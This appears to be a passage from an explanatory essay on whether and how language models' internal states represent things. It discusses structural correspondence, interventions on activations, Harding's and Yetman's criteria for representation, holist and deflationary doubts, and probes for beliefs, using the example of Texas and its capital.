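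The approval objection is the most serious for claims about the world, because it is a new form of the frog's problem. However, developers keep records of training and can repeat it with different feedback, so they can study what caused a model's dispositions much more directly than biologists can study what caused a frog's.

### Structural correspondence

Other theories compare a whole set of states with a whole set of things. In rats, certain brain cells are each most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the relations among the cells mirror the relations among the places. In a language model, the vectors for Texas, Oklahoma and Maine might be arranged somewhat like the places on a map. According to Artiga (2026), part of the appeal of such theories is that they aim to answer philosophers who would do without the concept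 of representation, by identifying processes that are difficult to explain without representations.

But correspondences are easy to find. Distances between activations in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence. The internal relations must causally affect the system's processing, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the external ones.

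A study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick provides some evidence of causal sensitivity. When a model answered that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, it added a particular vector to its activations. Adding the same vector when the model was about to answer "China" could make it answer "Beijing" instead. The intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases, so the vector is at most part of the mechanism. If a model treats US states similarly, adding one vector should change "Texas" to "Austin" and "California" to "Sacramento".

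The match with real places might still be a side effect of the match with texts, since texts about neighbouring states probably share many words. Williams proposes an experiment to test which match the model exploits. Researchers would adjust the activations to fit either the true relations between countries and capitals or the relations between words that often occur together. These may differ for Australia, which may be mentioned more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. The model exploits whichever correspondence improves its performance more. For a model with only pre-training, better performance means more probable text, and for one tuned with human feedback, it can mean truer answers.

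In 2023, Chen and colleagues did part of this by moving activations in two pre-trained models along directions associated with latitude and longitude. Moving them away from a city's true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, while moving them closer helped only slightly. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues scored the answers by truth rather than probability, and did not test whether the directions correspond to texts instead. The directions evidently affect the models' answers, but the experiment does not show that they represent places.

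Another test can help show whether a model uses the relations among colours or only recalls memorised pairs of codes and names. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 percent of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations among colours stayed the same, the figure was 36 percent, compared with 13 percent when they assigned names at random. The model therefore used relations among colours, although it could have learned them from the way people write about colour.

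### Role in a computation

Geiger and colleagues suggest in their work on computational explanation that a state can inherit its content from the variable it implements in an algorithm. Their example is a child who judges whether two pairs of pictures of faces show the same relation. If the child's brain first compares the two faces in one pair, the state that stores the result represents whether those faces have the same expression, because its causes and effects give it that role in the algorithm.

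In the Dallas prompt, the corresponding algorithm goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. This theory can distinguish representing Texas from representing Dallas. Replacing the model's internal intermediate state with one from a prompt about Houston should leave the answer "Austin" unchanged, but replacing it with one from a prompt about Oakland should change the answer.

Without further assumptions, an interchange intervention cannot show whether an internal state represents Texas or texts about Texas, because the result would be the same in both cases. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have content, and explain only the content of the states between them. If "Dallas" and "Austin" stand for cities, the internal state between them can stand for Texas. If they are only words, that state groups the names of certain cities with the name of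 a capital.

Geiger and colleagues want explanations to predict new cases, so their theory also suggests a test of how general the content is. If the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the same algorithm should work for arrows. Failure would suggest that the state represented sameness only for a limited set of pictures. In the Texas example, researchers could test whether the same features help the model answer questions about Texas's neighbours or its governor. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which locating such variables helped predict how language models behaved on unfamiliar versions of a task.

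### Harding's three criteria

Harding does not choose between the theories. Instead, she takes three conditions that many philosophers accept and turns them into tests:

| Criterion | Method | Result expected for Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Information: the activations carry information about a property | Train a probe and test it on new inputs | The probe predicts which state a city is in |
| Use: the system uses this information to perform its task | Make the information less certain while leaving other information intact | The model becomes less sure which capital to name |
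| Misrepresentation: an activation can be wrong about the property | Correct the activation on an input that the model gets wrong | The answer improves |

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes the formation of a representation, which makes a property decodable, from its use in later computation.

For the use criterion, let $h$ be an activation and $a(h)$ the activation after an intervention. Let $g_Z$ be a probe for the property in question, $Z$, and $g_Y$ a probe for any other property, $Y$. Harding requires

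$$H\big(g_Z(a(h))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0$$

The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain a probe's prediction is, and the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much a prediction has changed. The intervention must make predictions of $Z$ less certain without changing predictions of $Y$. This must hold for every probe that might read the activation as later layers do, which in practice means trying several small, accurate probes. The model's performance must also get worse in the expected way. If "Austin" becomes less likely relative to other capitals, that is evidence that the model uses information about the state. The intervention has probably damaged something else if the model produces nonsense.

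Suppose the model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Texarkana, Arkansas. To test whether it misrepresented the city's location, a researcher changes the activation until the location probes indicate Arkansas, without changing the readings of probes for other properties. If the model then answers "Little Rock", it had probably misrepresented the location.

Harding argues that ordinary activation patching is less suitable for this test because it inserts an activation from another prompt and assumes that the model represented the property correctly there. Patching shows what would happen if the model represented this city as it represented the other one, which may differ from what would happen if it represented this city correctly.

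Harding also criticises iterative null-space projection, the erasure method behind amnesic probing. It can leave behind information that a non-linear probe could still recover, and it can remove information about other properties. Suppose an activation is $(2, 1)$, a probe for Texas uses the direction $(1, 0)$, and a probe for the oil industry uses $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both probes give a score of 2. Projecting out the Texas direction changes the activation to $(0, 1)$, which reduces the Texas score to 0 and the oil score to 0.8. If the model then does worse, either loss could be the reason. When there are more properties than dimensions, some overlap between their directions is unavoidable.

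The method is also stronger than necessary, because it makes the probe as uncertain as possible when the criterion requires only that it become less certain. In the example, changing the activation to $(1, 1.75)$ would halve the Texas score and leave the oil score at 2. To find such changes in a real network, Harding suggests adjusting the activation by gradient descent with a loss that also penalises changes in the other probes' predictions:

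$$L = \text{CE}\big(p,\, g_Z(h')\big) + \sum_{Y \neq Z}\lambda_Y\,\text{CE}\big(g_Y(h),\, g_Y(h')\big)$$

$h'$ is the adjusted activation, $p$ is the prediction the researcher wants from the $Z$ probe, CE is the cross-entropy loss, and $\lambda_Y$ sets how much weight is given to leaving $Y$ unchanged. Researchers still have to decide which other properties to include. If two properties are so closely correlated that researchers cannot change one without the other, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which one the activation represents. Texas and the usual content of texts about Texas could be such a pair.

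### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman proposes a set of conditions that are jointly sufficient, though perhaps not necessary, for a system's internal state to represent something:

- The state carries information about it.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

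Simple probes can test whether a state contains information that the network could use, because a much larger network could compute anything that a small probe can. Interventions can test the state's role in behaviour.

Unlike Harding's criteria, Yetman's conditions do not refer to a particular task. A map of Toronto helps explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other, so Yetman thinks having the map should not depend on a single journey. This is a reason to test the Texas features on many kinds of question about Texas.

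Yetman also drops the misrepresentation criterion, which assumes that accurate representations explain success and inaccurate ones explain failure. A driver who uses only highways can succeed with a map that is accurate only for highways. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Accuracy therefore explains success or failure only together with how the system uses the representation.

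This is a good objection to Harding's test. Correcting the side streets would not help the highway driver, so the test would miss those errors. But the objection leaves open whether a representation must be capable of error, and the map in the example does misrepresent the side streets. Without some standard of error, Yetman's conditions cannot exclude "Texas or Texarkana" as the content of the Texas features. Yetman does not offer them as an account of what determines content, and remains neutral on whether language models represent the world or only text.

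### Doubts about content

Holists about meaning hold that the content of a state depends on its relations to all the others. If they are right, labelling features one at a time is a mistake, and two models that disagreed about any fact concerning Texas might share no state that represents Texas. The philosopher Paul Churchland answered this kind of worry by arguing that contents can be similar without being identical, and that different networks can arrange their activations in similar ways. Researchers could also change one fact in a model, such as who the governor of Texas is, and check whether swaps involving the capital still work. If they do, that part of the state's role does not depend on everything else.

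The evidence that networks have similar arrangements is weaker than it first seemed. In 2024, Huh and colleagues reported that the internal geometry of different models becomes more alike as the models improve, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which found that larger models are also more likely to look similar by chance. Correcting for this removed many of the apparent similarities, though some more local ones remained. Landau and Keren add that even genuine similarity would not determine content, since the models might only have learned similar useful structures.

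Other critics doubt that text alone can give a model content about the world. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, until it can impersonate one of the islanders. Bender and Koller argued that it could not know what messages about coconuts mean, because it has never encountered a coconut.

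One view is that a language model's states can represent things in the world because they correlate with words, which correlate with things. Williams sees a serious difficulty with this, because people often write about things that are absent, false or fictional. Williams suggests instead that a model could represent the world without direct contact by exploiting a structural correspondence between its states and the world. Others argue that a model's words can refer to things because it belongs to a community of language users, much as a person can refer to Texas without having been there. That would give content to the model's words, but not necessarily to its internal states.

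Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, holds that language models represent a class of appropriate texts that their makers have constructed, rather than directly representing the world. The claim is about what the whole model represents, in the way a scientific model represents its subject, so the model could still use a state for Texas to produce such texts. For models that also process images, researchers could test whether an unlabelled outline of Texas activates the same features as the word "Texas". If it does, that would be evidence against the view that these features represent only the word, though the model might have learned the connection from captions.

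The most general doubt is whether content is a further fact about the network at all. The philosopher Frances Egan treats content as a gloss that researchers add to a mathematical description of a system to connect that description with the task they want to explain. On this view, the better label for a state might be "Texas" for someone studying factual errors, and "texts that mention Texas" for someone studying how the model predicts words. No experiment could decide between Egan's view and its rivals, because both sides can accept every result about causes and effects.

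Yetman replies that representations explain behaviour in a way that a purely physical description does not. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder by many routes, and describing the muscle movements for each would miss what they have in common. Shea adds that such explanations often work because natural selection and learning tend to produce systems whose internal states have useful relations to the world and interact to perform a task. Egan could accept both points. The remaining disagreement is about whether a state can be mistaken by the system's own standards or only by standards that a researcher brings to it.

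### Propositions and attitudes

Even if the features represent Texas, the model may not represent any fact about Texas. Unlike the concept of Texas, the proposition "Dallas is in Texas" can be true or false. Williams and colleagues credit David Chalmers with pointing out that general talk of "features" obscures this difference. In 2025, Chalmers proposed propositional interpretability, which aims to identify a system's attitudes to propositions, such as what it believes and wants. One of its challenges is "thought logging", or keeping a record of all the relevant attitudes over time.

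A method that finds concepts may not find propositions. Features for Dallas, Denver, Texas and Colorado could all be active to the same degree on "Dallas is in Texas and Denver is in Colorado" and on "Dallas is in Colorado and Denver is in Texas". To identify the propositions, researchers would have to find what differs in the model's activations between the two sentences, and show that swapping it changes which city the model places in which state.

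Identifying the attitude a system takes towards a proposition requires another kind of evidence. An AI agent might represent "the report is finished" as a belief, in which case it should stop working, or as a goal, in which case it should continue until the report is finished. A probe that detects the proposition would give the same reading in both cases, but an experimenter could strengthen the state and see whether the agent tends to stop or continue. Yetman's conditions cover only states that describe how things are, so they do not apply to goals.

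Researchers have made most progress on belief, by training probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such probes on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The probes were 72 to 97 percent accurate on six sets of statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably learned something that was only correlated with truth in the original data. Marks and Tegmark responded by building better datasets and using interventions to test whether the directions they found affected the model's outputs.

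In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. For example, a model that believes Dallas is in Texas should also reject the statement that Dallas is not in Texas. Changing the model's internal state so that it places Dallas in Oklahoma should make the model accept that statement, and name Oklahoma City instead of Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They hold that an internal state can meet these requirements to different degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.
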